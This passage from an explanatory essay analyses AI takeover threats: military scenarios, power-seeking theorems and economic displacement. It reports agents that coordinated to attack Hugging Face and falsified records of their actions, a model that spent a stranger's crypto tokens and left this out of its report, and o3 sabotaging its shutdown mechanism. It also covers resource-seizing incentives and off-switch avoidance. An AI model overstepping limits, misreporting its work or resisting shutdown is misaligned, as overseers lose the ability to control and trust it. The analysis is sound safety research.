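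An AI system might also need less force of its own if people fought for it. Shulman compared this with the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which most of the conquering army were local allies whom the Spanish later subjugated. A misaligned system could offer technology to countries that had fallen behind. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept, but Shulman replied that each would worry that another would accept first.

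### Whether people would notice in time

People might keep using an AI system even after finding signs that it is working against them. In the scenario *AI 2027*, researchers find such signs in Agent-4, the system that later designs Agent-5, and newspapers report the story. A committee of company leaders and officials then votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, because the Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

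AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the story by giving the leading company two strong American competitors. The US government has another company's model examine Agent-4, and after an inconclusive but worrying result the president orders Agent-4 shut down. By then, Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the copy has joined forces with China's leading AI. In this version, competition between AI systems gives people an ally in the US but also gives the misaligned Agent-4 an ally in China. Both stories are fiction, but they are useful for showing which decisions would matter.

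Shulman suggests that a misaligned system might give itself away because its developers will eventually replace it with a newer one, which may have different goals. If it would rather act early than be replaced, it may try to take over before it is strong enough to succeed, which would give people a warning.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

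The test measured hacking ability. Each agent had to use a known weakness in software to retrieve a hidden string of data, and some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

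The agents were well organised. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted these often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond what they had been asked to do. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale.

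The incident bears on whether separate AI systems would act together. Hundreds of agents with separate tasks, and no intended means of communication, formed a large joint operation without anyone telling them to, which a sceptic could previously have argued would not happen. The incident is no evidence that AI systems hold armed force or would turn it on people, because none of these agents was a weapon or controlled one, and they were trying to pass a test, not to take power.

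The conditions were unusually favourable for cooperation, though. All the agents came from one company, faced similar problems and gained from the same solution, whereas two rival states' defence systems would come from different developers and would be trying to defeat each other. The incident therefore makes it more believable that agents within one military could act together, but it is much weaker evidence for the kind of bargain between enemies that *AI 2027* describes.

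The version of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Its refusal did not stop the attack. A military could require several agents to approve an action, so that one refusal would block it, but this would help only if the agents didn't all make the same misjudgement. The roughly 500 agents that exchanged messages without joining the attack should not be counted as refusals. According to METR, the vast majority of the agents active on the message board that afternoon took part.

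METR's numbers are probably more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. The investigators had too many long transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, although METR says the text notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

The break-in was not unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving leading developers' agents. In some, the agents did things their users had not wanted, and in others they escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. The incidents vary greatly in seriousness, and nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many agents were running.

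Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much stronger conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She fears that a hidden group of agents could establish itself inside an AI company, draw in newer models and gain control of the company's research. If governments and militaries fully depend on the company's systems by then, the agents could seize armed force.

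Cotra presents "halfway" as an impression. The July agents could cooperate and deceive on a larger scale than before, which supports the early part of her account. Whether AI systems could go from controlling an AI company to controlling an army depends on how much control governments have handed over to them, and the break-in provides no information about that.

### Fuel, switches and separate systems

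The most obvious obstacle to a takeover by machines is that weapons outside human control would still need fuel, ammunition and maintenance. Dubber and Lazar (2025) make this point in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, and conclude that a single rogue weapon would be more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. As with a dictator's machine army, this dependence would protect people only until robots took over the supply and repair work. An AI system that acted in the next few years would have to win before its weapons ran out of supplies, or persuade or threaten people into providing more.

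People can also build in overrides. Dubber and Lazar cite public statements by nuclear-armed states in favour of keeping launch authority away from AI. A physical switch that cuts the power is better than a software override, because a system that controls the computer can't use it to disable the switch. Someone still has to press the switch, however, and the gradual version would make the sudden version harder to stop. If a country's whole air defence depends on the system, cutting the power leaves the country open to attack, and officers who are unsure whether the system is misbehaving may hesitate for too long.

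Shulman adds that an AI able to make a devastating biological weapon could threaten to use it if anyone attacked its data centres. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the scenario gives only one side the benefits of advanced AI, and that a biological attack would be far from certain to succeed if defenders had it too. This objection depends on the defenders' AI being on their side, but in Shulman's scenario the misaligned systems have already taken over all of it.

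The fragmentation of military equipment may be the best protection at present against AI systems taking control of armed force. Armed forces use equipment of many ages from many manufacturers, often on separate networks, and much of it contains no AI. A system that controlled one country's drones would not control its submarines, let alone another country's army. But armed forces have reason to connect their systems, since a ship and an aircraft that share data fight better together. They may also come to rely on models from the same few AI companies. Separate networks would then offer less protection, because models on different networks could have the same hidden goal.

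If AI systems did win, people might resist as guerrillas. Patel pointed to Afghanistan and Vietnam, where poorly armed fighters outlasted the United States. Shulman answered that American forces were under moral, legal and political constraints, and that AI could watch a whole population through phones and cameras. His answer is persuasive for a system that already controls the territory, but it doesn't show whether a system could gain that control.

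### Why military cyber agents might be the likelier danger

Dubber and Lazar argue that researchers have worried too much about physical weapons. They are more concerned about military cyber agents, meaning AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction. Software needs no fuel or ammunition, and it can copy itself. If a military cyber agent escaped and spread to computers in many countries, defenders would have to find every copy, and they might never know whether they had succeeded.

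States also have reasons to build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies. Threatening to cut these off can coerce an enemy, and a small country without nuclear weapons could use an agent that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys the country's government. Fear of falling behind would encourage states to deploy the agents before testing them properly. On this account, the agents could be dangerous without being superintelligent or seeking power, because the military would have designed them to attack services that people depend on.

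In 2025 Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military cyber agent. They thought AI tools could already handle almost every stage of an attack separately, but were weakest at the autonomous decision-making needed to complete a mission. The Hugging Face attack suggests that AI has since improved at this, because agents planned and ran the operation over several days. But there were many of them, they ran on a leading company's computers, and they attacked a website, which is easier than keeping a country's electricity off.

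One objection is that autonomous agents will fail when they meet something unexpected. Dubber and Lazar reply that software can interpret computer networks more easily than a battlefield, because data travels in standard formats. They note that two simple programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion in damage, although neither could adapt. Another objection is that large AI models would be easy to detect as they spread. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations without anyone noticing in time. They accept, however, that an agent scattered across many computers would be slow, which would limit how well it could respond and hide.

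Their case for a serious catastrophe is stronger than any case for lasting disempowerment. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes events on the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. The two 2017 programs did damage worth less than 0.02 percent of that year's world output. A far more capable agent could do much more harm, and long power cuts can kill many people, but engineers can repair equipment and operate some of it by hand. To rule people and not just injure them, a cyber agent would also need something like control of physical weapons, or threats that governments gave in to for years.

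### Whether autonomous weapons make a difference

One view is that weapons already in service are irrelevant, because an AI capable of taking over could make or hack whatever it needed. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that takes control of general-purpose robots and uses them to release biological weapons. Shulman notes that factory robots would give an AI physical power even if no country had built a robot army. Biological weapons also cause most of the deaths in *AI 2027*. The opposing view is that a less capable system, unable to design a pathogen or build a factory, could take over if people had already put it in charge of an arsenal.

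Both views can be right about different levels of capability. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that misaligned AI becomes able to make its own weapons, and that such a system would succeed in taking over half the time, whatever weapons already existed. Suppose there is another 10 percent chance that the most capable misaligned AI falls short of that level, and would succeed 1 percent of the time without existing autonomous weapons and 20 percent of the time with them. Existing autonomous weapons then raise the total risk of a takeover from 5.1 percent to 7 percent, entirely through the less capable systems. Someone who expects AI to pass through that lower level quickly, before armies have automated much, will think the weapons add very little risk.

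In *AI 2027*, an arms race leads both governments to remove humans from military decisions and let AI run the factories, because each fears the other's weapons. The weapons themselves do little of the killing. They would also replace people who might otherwise fight back. An AI system that seized a robot factory today would face armies of human soldiers, whom it could not reprogram. If robots had replaced most of those soldiers, the system would have far fewer opponents and might be able to take control of some of the robots.

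## Why an AI system might seize resources

An AI system could come into conflict with people because they hold things it can use, even if it has no wish to harm or rule them. A robot whose only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee needs battery power and money, and it has to stay switched on because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Money and staying on are instrumental goals for the robot, as computing power was for Bales's stock-trading system. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses Russell's line to explain Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal.

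The worry about resources comes mainly from goals that a system can always achieve more fully, rather than from limited goals such as getting someone a cup of coffee. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that highly capable AI systems of almost any design would have incentives to preserve themselves, protect their current goals and amass resources. Bostrom refined this into the convergence thesis in 2012. Benson-Tilsen and Soares restate the reasoning in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). A system can turn matter into computers, space probes or defences, all of which need energy, and more computing power helps it find better plans. This applies to a system whose goal is to cure cancer as much as to one whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that even a program trying to prove a mathematical conjecture might consume the Earth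 to build supercomputers.

Extra resources usually don't reduce what an AI system can do, because it can leave them unused. The exception is when other people are watching, since a hoard of computers can attract the police. For most goals, some extra resource would allow a better result, so a system that always picks the plan with the best result will acquire that resource unless doing so takes too much time or other resources, or damages something the system values.

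### A universe made of bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned this argument into mathematics. They divide the universe into regions. The agent acts in each region, and its actions change the region's state and may use up or produce resources that it can spend elsewhere. Its utility, the score it tries to maximise, is the sum of its scores for the final state of every region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

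The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the agent's score. The researchers call a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it yields new resources and replaces whatever it uses, as solar panels eventually replace the energy used to make them.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that contains a cheap lunch, and the resources gained there would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then takes resources from that region. The result also holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

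They illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the rows it cares about. Burning a bit destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, which the agent can spend to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent's row is 0000 and the people's row is 1111. If the agent leaves the people's row alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to change the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns the people's row, it can change all four of its own bits and score 4. An agent that is indifferent to the people's row therefore destroys all of it.

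Suppose instead that each 1 in the people's row is worth *w* points to the agent. Leaving the row alone then scores 2 + 4*w*, and burning it still scores 4. The agent burns the row whenever *w* is below one half, so it can care somewhat about the people's row and still destroy it. Caring more does not make people safe either, because the agent cares about 1s and not about what people want. If people preferred their row to read 0101, the agent would burn or change nearly all the 0s.

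The proof assumes an agent that always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that no real system can do this, and that their result may reveal little about which plans a limited system would find. Their agent is also outside the universe it acts on, so nobody can switch it off unless the modeller adds a special rule. And it scores only the final state, so it gives no weight to how it gets there, even if it steals.

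### Why an agent might keep its options open

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* summarises a result by Turner and colleagues (2021), who define the "power" of a situation as its average value across a wide range of possible goals. They prove that the best way to pursue a randomly chosen goal tends to lead through situations with high power.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. Behind one, somebody switches it off. Behind the other, it can choose any of three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes gets a random score between 0 and 1, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so in three cases out of four the agent does best by avoiding the off switch. Being switched off scores 0.5 on average, while the other door scores 0.75 because the agent can pick the best of three outcomes. With 99 outcomes behind the second door, the agent would do best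 by avoiding the off switch in 99 cases out of 100.

The agent in this example avoids the off switch because most of the goals it might have are met by outcomes other than shutdown, not because it was given a goal of surviving. The theorem is about having options rather than taking things from people, but an agent usually gets more options by having more money, energy and computing power.

### Three people and one AI in the jungle

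*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) uses an economic model of a "jungle", in which people do not trade and the stronger take from the weaker. Taking uses up no resources, and the weak cannot form alliances. Proposition 1 shows that if an AI is stronger than every person and would still benefit from more resources even if it already had them all, the only equilibrium is one in which the AI takes everything.

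Gans models a whole continuum of people, but three are enough to see how this works:

| | Strength | Starts with | Ends with, if the AI always wants more | Ends with, if the AI has no use for more than 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 5 | 0 | |
| Ben | 0.6 | 3 | 0 | 5 between the three of them |
| Carla | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | |
| AI | 1.1 | 0 | 12 | 7 |

If the AI always wants more, it gains by taking any unit that humans still hold, so it stops only when it has all 12. If it has no use for more than 7 units, the second condition fails and the result no longer holds, because the AI has no reason to take the last 5. Gans makes the same point in general terms, noting that people may be left with less but will have something.

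Even an AI that takes a limited amount of resources may leave too little for everyone to survive. If each of the three people needs 2 units to stay alive, 5 units will support only two of them. For all three to survive, the AI could take no more than 6 units.

The model also has the strange implication that, without the AI, Carla would take everything from Ana and Ben if she always wanted more. In real societies, strong people seldom manage this, partly because weaker people band together against them and enforce property laws. Proposition 1 requires the AI to be stronger than each person separately, but a real AI would have to overpower people acting together, which is much harder.

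Gans then relaxes two of his assumptions. The first concerns which resources the AI can use. Making paperclips takes metal, so a paperclip-making AI has no use for most resources until it invents ways to make paperclips out of other things. It may therefore want more resources as its technology improves. The second concerns the resources the AI uses to become stronger. Suppose that becoming stronger than Ana takes 1 unit, overtaking Ben takes another 2 and overtaking Carla another 6. Ana and Ben are worth robbing, but Carla is not, because she has only 4 units. Gans's Proposition 2 gives conditions under which the AI still overtakes everyone, the simplest being that each further step in strength brings in more than it uses. The AI also needs resources for its first step, so if it starts with nothing, it must first persuade people to give it something or offer them a service in return.

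Gans's most surprising result is that a paperclip AI might choose to stay weak. If it could gain power only by building a second AI that specialised in gaining power, it would not build one, because the second AI could take its resources, just as an AI could take people's. This result assumes that an AI cannot improve itself while keeping its original goal. If an AI can do this, the danger returns, and Gans says that his paper cannot settle whether it can.

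### Whether the theorems describe trained systems

Developers do not draw goals at random, and training does not produce perfect maximisers. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the convergence thesis, and that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems, including Turner's, establish it. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, describes the thesis as the claim that many kinds of agent will find power useful for their goals and hence will pursue it. However, an agent can find something useful without pursuing it. Most people would find a billion dollars useful, but few organise their lives around getting it, and fewer still would rob a bank.

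The example of the two doors shows how much the random goals matter. Suppose that training gives the agent a fixed score for being switched off when its user wants that, while the other outcomes keep their random scores:

| Other outcomes | Avoids the off switch if its score is random | If training sets its score at 0.9 | If training sets its score at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 27% | 0% |
| 10 | 91% | 65% | 0% |
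| 50 | 98% | 99% | 0% |

A trained preference of 0.9 is a good safeguard when there are only three alternatives, but it is almost useless when there are 50, because at least one of them will nearly always score higher. A preference at the very top of the scale works for any number of alternatives. Developers might hope that training also removes the agent's preferences for the other 50 outcomes, which the table treats as random. Whether it does depends on how training works, which a theorem cannot establish.

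The philosopher Dmitri Gallow makes a related criticism in "Instrumental Divergence". According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), which replies to him, Gallow argues that random desires bias choices in certain directions but don't guarantee them, and that the biases depend on how one specifies the range of possible desires. He still finds some bias towards keeping one's present desires and towards choices that leave more choices later. *The Veto Variable* treats people's power to override an AI system as a disadvantage to the system whatever its goal, so it doesn't need to assume anything about how goals are distributed. But the paper concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

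*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly answers the critics. In many situations, nobody can rank an agent's options by power. For example, a million dollars and a small data centre each allow things that the other does not, so the thesis cannot predict which one an agent will choose. The paper argues that convergence becomes a better guide when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would allow almost everything the alternatives do. The bottom row of the table fits this argument, which also implies that the theorems predict least about today's systems, since they have no such chance, and that good behaviour now is weak evidence of how a far more powerful system would behave.

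*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that training may reward AI systems for seeking power discreetly, because gaining power often helps with the tasks that earn rewards and developers can punish only the power-seeking they see. The paper cites a 2023 experiment in which the language models that researchers had trained to maximise their score in a game took the most power-seeking actions. This supports the link between maximising and seeking power, although a game's designers decide how much gaining power raises the score.

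### Costs, small goals and rules

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that although space holds far more energy than Earth, an AI system that builds solar panels in the asteroid belt can still gain from stripping the Earth, unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. They note that sunlight brings each square metre of land around 10 million joules a day, nearly 3 kilowatt-hours, and that the living matter on an average square metre stores roughly ten times as much. These figures show that the Earth has energy worth taking, but they leave out the resources needed to overcome human resistance. The argument works for a system so powerful that resistance barely matters. For a weaker one, overcoming resistance could use more resources than any other part of the effort, and trade might serve it better.

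An AI might keep acquiring resources even if its goal seems easy to satisfy. Gans reports Bostrom's argument that an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips might never stop, because it could not be completely certain that it had counted correctly and would go on building computers to check. But if the first count leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of error and each recount divides that chance by ten, the chance after nine recounts is one in a trillion. A system that placed the slightest value on saving electricity would surely have stopped by then. Bostrom's argument therefore applies only to a system that values nothing besides its goal, and developers have every reason not to build one.

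But a limit on an AI system's goal is harder to specify than it seems. In 1956 Herbert Simon suggested agents that accept any plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building a second, unlimited agent to do the job might also be good enough, because a goal can limit the result without limiting the means.

A system might also care about people, but the toy world of bits showed that this care has to be strong enough and about the right things. Or it might care about rules. A system trained never to use another person's property without permission cares about how it reaches a result, so the proof about stripping regions, which covers only final states, does not apply to it. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the formal results describe future AI systems. But the rule has to cover cases its developers never thought of, and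 the system has to apply it honestly even when breaking it would help.

### What current systems have done

Evidence about current systems is easy to misread because an AI agent can acquire resources for different reasons. An agent told to earn as much as it can is following instructions when it earns money, and a faulty script might rent a thousand servers by accident. The convergence thesis instead predicts that an agent with some other task will take resources nobody offered it, because they help with that task.

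On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model spent someone else's cryptocurrency test tokens to carry out a task, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The model had to update a cryptocurrency trading app and run its code on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network that charges fees in test tokens. The prompt gave the model no tokens and no permission to spend anyone else's. After failing to get free tokens from services for developers, the model wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were public. It found one with enough tokens and paid the fees from it.

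The model's reasoning had addressed whether this was acceptable. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes the reasoning, which described the funds as "effectively abandoned" and the currency as "valueless". The model's final report left out where the money had come from, and OpenAI discovered the spending only on 25 September, when it audited earlier runs.

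This is a clear case of an instrumental goal, since the model sought the tokens only to finish its task. The model also reasoned its way out of following a rule. But the harm was tiny, and neither account suggests that the model took more than the fees or sought money again after finishing. The case supports the claim that agents will take what they need, but not that they will take all they can get. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were likewise working on an assigned test and, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, not on a goal they had chosen.

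The best-known report of an agent acquiring computing power is much harder to interpret. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes a coding agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged attempts from the team's training servers to reach the internal network, along with traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred across several runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team found that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and had used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the prompts or required by the tasks.

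Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the story to a wide audience in March, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected it with convergent instrumental goals. The paper is weak evidence for that connection because it gives no number of episodes, no amount mined and no logs. It is also unclear whether ROME or one of the other models that generated its training examples was responsible. A follow-up statement on X, attributed to Alibaba, gave a different account, in which the agent had been asked to investigate unusually high processor use on a server and had simulated a miner to create something suspicious to find. According to the statement, the whole episode took place in an isolated sandbox, which is hard to reconcile with a connection to an outside computer.

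If the statement is right, the mining was an accident in a badly understood exercise. If the paper is right, the mining was unprompted and alarming, but it would still not be a case of acquiring resources as a means to an end, because it did not help with the task and nothing suggests that the agent planned to spend the proceeds.

| Case | Did anyone ask for it? | Did it help with the task? | Kind of behaviour |
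|---|---|---|---|
| Test tokens from a stranger's wallet | No | Yes | Unprompted, as a means to an assigned task |
| ROME's mining, according to the paper | No | No | Unprompted, purpose unknown |
| ROME's mining, according to the later statement | Not directly | The agent seems to have thought so | Accidental |
| Models trained to win a game | Yes, through the score | Yes | Instructed |

Controlled tests have mostly looked at behaviour related to seizing resources. Staying switched on, for example, is also an instrumental goal, and in a 2025 experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. That same year Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested its own models and OpenAI's. It judged none of them "egregiously misaligned" but found concerning behaviour from all of them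 in simulated environments. Neither exercise measured how much a model would accumulate if it had the chance, which is the evidence most needed to assess the argument about resources.

How often AI systems take resources in real use is also unknown. Grigera Naón reports that OpenAI's public list of misalignment incidents had reached 19 by October 2026, but the list covers many things besides taking resources. It also includes only incidents that somebody noticed, and the wallet case went unnoticed for three months.

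### Ability, motive and limits

All three formal models assume that the AI is able to seize resources. The agent in the world of bits can burn any row, and the AI in the jungle is the strongest by assumption. A system needs this ability to seize anything, and AI progress may provide it, but the ability does not explain why a system would use it. A modest motive is plausible, because some resources help with almost any task and at least one agent has already taken what it needed without permission.

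The argument that an AI system would seize resources depends mostly on the absence of limits. A system that takes a few tokens would go on to take everything only if it always benefited from having more, no rule stopped it, and taking more continued to require little effort or risk. Police, owners and rivals are less able to deter a stronger system, so as AI systems grow stronger, safety depends more on the limits in their own goals. Critics of the theorems are right that nobody has shown those limits will be missing, but nobody has shown that training can reliably instill them either. The wallet case is a small example of a rule that failed to hold when it became inconvenient.

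Limiting each system's demand for resources would also not limit the total demand. In the jungle, an AI that wants only 2 of the 12 units leaves 10 for the three people, but six such AIs would want all 12. If companies keep adding systems because each one is profitable, people could run short of land and energy even though no single system wants very much.

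## How AI could price people out of land, energy and food

Companies could leave people short of land and energy by buying more of both, without using force. A person's subsistence cost is what they must spend to stay alive. Much of that spending goes to rival resources, meaning that one buyer's use leaves less for others. Food requires farmland and fuel, and a home requires land and heating.

### The Malthusian argument

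In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population grows until food runs short, so better farming leads to more people rather than richer ones. This describes most of history before the Industrial Revolution fairly well. Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, apply the same reasoning to a world with two populations, people and AI systems, which need some of the same inputs. Their argument has five steps:

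1. AI systems do more and more of the work that people do, and do it more cheaply, so employers pay people less for it.
2. AI systems multiply much faster than people. Industry gets better every year at turning silicon, aluminium and energy into more AI, while human biology barely changes.
3. At first most people gain. The machines mainly need things like silicon, which people hardly use, and cheap machine labour makes humanity richer as a whole.
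4. As the machines multiply, competition for land and energy drives up their prices, because nobody can make much more of either.
5. Necessities come to cost more than many people earn, so people cut back, and eventually the human population shrinks.

Korinek and Stiglitz point out that people now choose how many children to have, so the population would shrink even without famine if enough of them decided they couldn't afford the space and schooling. Employers might also leave people unemployed rather than hire them at very low wages, because they gain little from workers who are too hungry to work.

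The argument is strongest if people do not own the AI systems, as Korinek and Stiglitz assume when they describe the two populations as rivals. If people do own them, the owners receive what the machines earn, so the outcome depends on how many people are owners. Korinek and Stiglitz also accept that AI might overcome one shortage after another, much as technology has so far kept fossil fuels from running out.

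### What a worker would need to survive

Suppose staying alive costs a worker $1,000 a year, of which $400 goes to land and energy, mostly through food and rent. Competition from machines then cuts the worker's wage to $500 and triples the price of land and energy. Staying alive now costs $1,800 a year, $1,200 for land and energy and $600 for everything else, so the worker is $1,300 short. A neighbour with the same wage and $26,000 of capital earning 5 percent a year could cover the shortfall with the $1,300 return. A government payment of $1,300 a year would do the same for the first worker.

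Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Subsistence cost | Shortfall at a wage of $500 | Capital needed at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,800 | $1,300 | $26,000 |
| Other goods cost half as much | $1,500 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Other goods are free | $1,200 | $700 | $14,000 |
| Land and energy prices double instead of tripling | $1,400 | $900 | $18,000 |
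| The worker owns enough land and solar panels | $600 | $100 | $2,000 |

AI would probably make manufactured goods much cheaper. But once land and energy alone cost more than people earn in wages, people couldn't live on those wages even if clothes and medicine were free. Owning scarce resources such as land and energy would help them much more than cheaper goods would.

The kind of capital also matters. If land and energy prices tripled again, subsistence would cost $4,200, and a bond that still paid $1,300 would leave its owner $2,400 short. Land would protect its owner because its rent would rise too. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that people would sell such assets to AI systems, which may be more patient than people and able to outbid any human buyer. A family that sold its farm for what seemed like a very good price might later be unable to buy food.

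About four in ten adults worldwide have less than $10,000 of wealth, according to the bank UBS, so they would have little to sell. What happened to them would depend on transfers from governments or charities.

### How far wages could fall

The example simply assumed that wages would halve. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, explains why they might fall even further. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work. His model of the economy is a standard one:

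Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (people and AI together), K is capital such as factories and railways, and W is land. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which in this model is aY/L.

Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and AI multiplies both labour and capital by 100 while the amount of land stays the same. Output and the rent on each piece of land both rise about 63-fold, while the wage falls by 37 percent. Human workers' share of output falls from 60 percent to 0.6 percent. If labour grows 100-fold but capital doesn't grow, the wage falls by 84 percent.

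Better technology can prevent the fall in wages. In the first case, a 58 percent improvement would restore the original wage, and a world with that much AI labour might achieve this quickly. Barnett thinks technology could well keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives. But he expects progress to slow eventually, since even 1 percent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. After that, adding more AI workers would keep pushing wages down. Without AGI, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and labour becomes scarce. With AGI, wages could fall to the cost of running a machine that does the same job, which could be far less than the cost of a person's food.

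Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His argument from the limits of physics does little to support the 20-year estimate, because progress could continue for centuries before reaching those limits. That estimate depends on his other argument, that companies could add AI workers much faster than anyone could build the railways and factories those workers need.

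Changes in the shorter term will probably be much smaller. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which output is 32 percent higher by 2030. In that case, wages for cognitive work are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would.

### Horses and comparative advantage

Pessimists often compare workers with horses. Britain had about 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that all of them could have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed. The comparison fits workers who have only their labour to sell. It fits most citizens of rich countries less well, because they can own land and vote for pensions.

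Optimists reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 pages of code or give 20 haircuts, while a person can write one page or give one haircut. The AI system gives up five pages of code for each haircut, while the person gives up only one, so the person should cut hair and the AI system should write code.

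This shows that people will still have work worth doing, but it doesn't determine their wages. If AI labour is scarce and costs $200 an hour, a haircut by machine costs $10, so a person who gives one haircut an hour can earn at most $10 an hour. If companies keep adding machines until AI labour costs $2 an hour, a haircut by machine costs 10 cents. The person still has a comparative advantage in haircuts but earns 10 cents an hour, or $250 for a year of 2,500 hours. Barnett makes the same objection, that the principle is compatible with any wage, however low. It doesn't protect workers once running another machine to do their job costs less than they need to live on.

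The principle guarantees that trading with machines leaves people no worse off than refusing to trade and producing for each other, as they did before. But they would need land to grow their own food, and those who rent their land would have to outbid the machines' owners for it.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less alarming conclusion about work. He separates bottleneck work, which growth can't continue without, from supplementary work, such as much of entertainment and hospitality. AI takes over all of the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the rest. As Fortune (2026) explains his argument, much of what people do for a living isn't important enough to replace. Labour's share of the economy still falls towards zero, because growth comes from computing power rather than human work.

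In Restrepo's model, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same job, so they can either rise or collapse. Suppose an hour of bookkeeping takes two units of computing power, and each unit could earn $5 doing something else. The bookkeeper's hourly wage is then $10. If better software cuts the requirement to one unit, while new uses raise the value of a unit to $20, the wage rises to $20. If the requirement falls to a tenth of a unit and a unit is still worth $20, the wage falls to $2.

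In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note that his predictions are about a world with abundant computing resources. Those resources would use a lot of energy and some land, so food prices could rise faster than wages even if workers earned more than they do today.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a version of this scenario with computer emulations of human brains, which he called "ems". Companies can copy an em in moments, so wages fall to roughly what it costs to run one, and ordinary people can't compete. The economy might double every month or so, making people who invested beforehand rich, but those without savings, insurance or charity could starve. If rents rise as fast as output, as they do in Barnett's model, investments that only keep pace with the economy might not buy any more land.

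These views differ mainly on when a person without capital could live on a wage:

| View | What happens to wages | When a wage is enough to live on |
|---|---|---|
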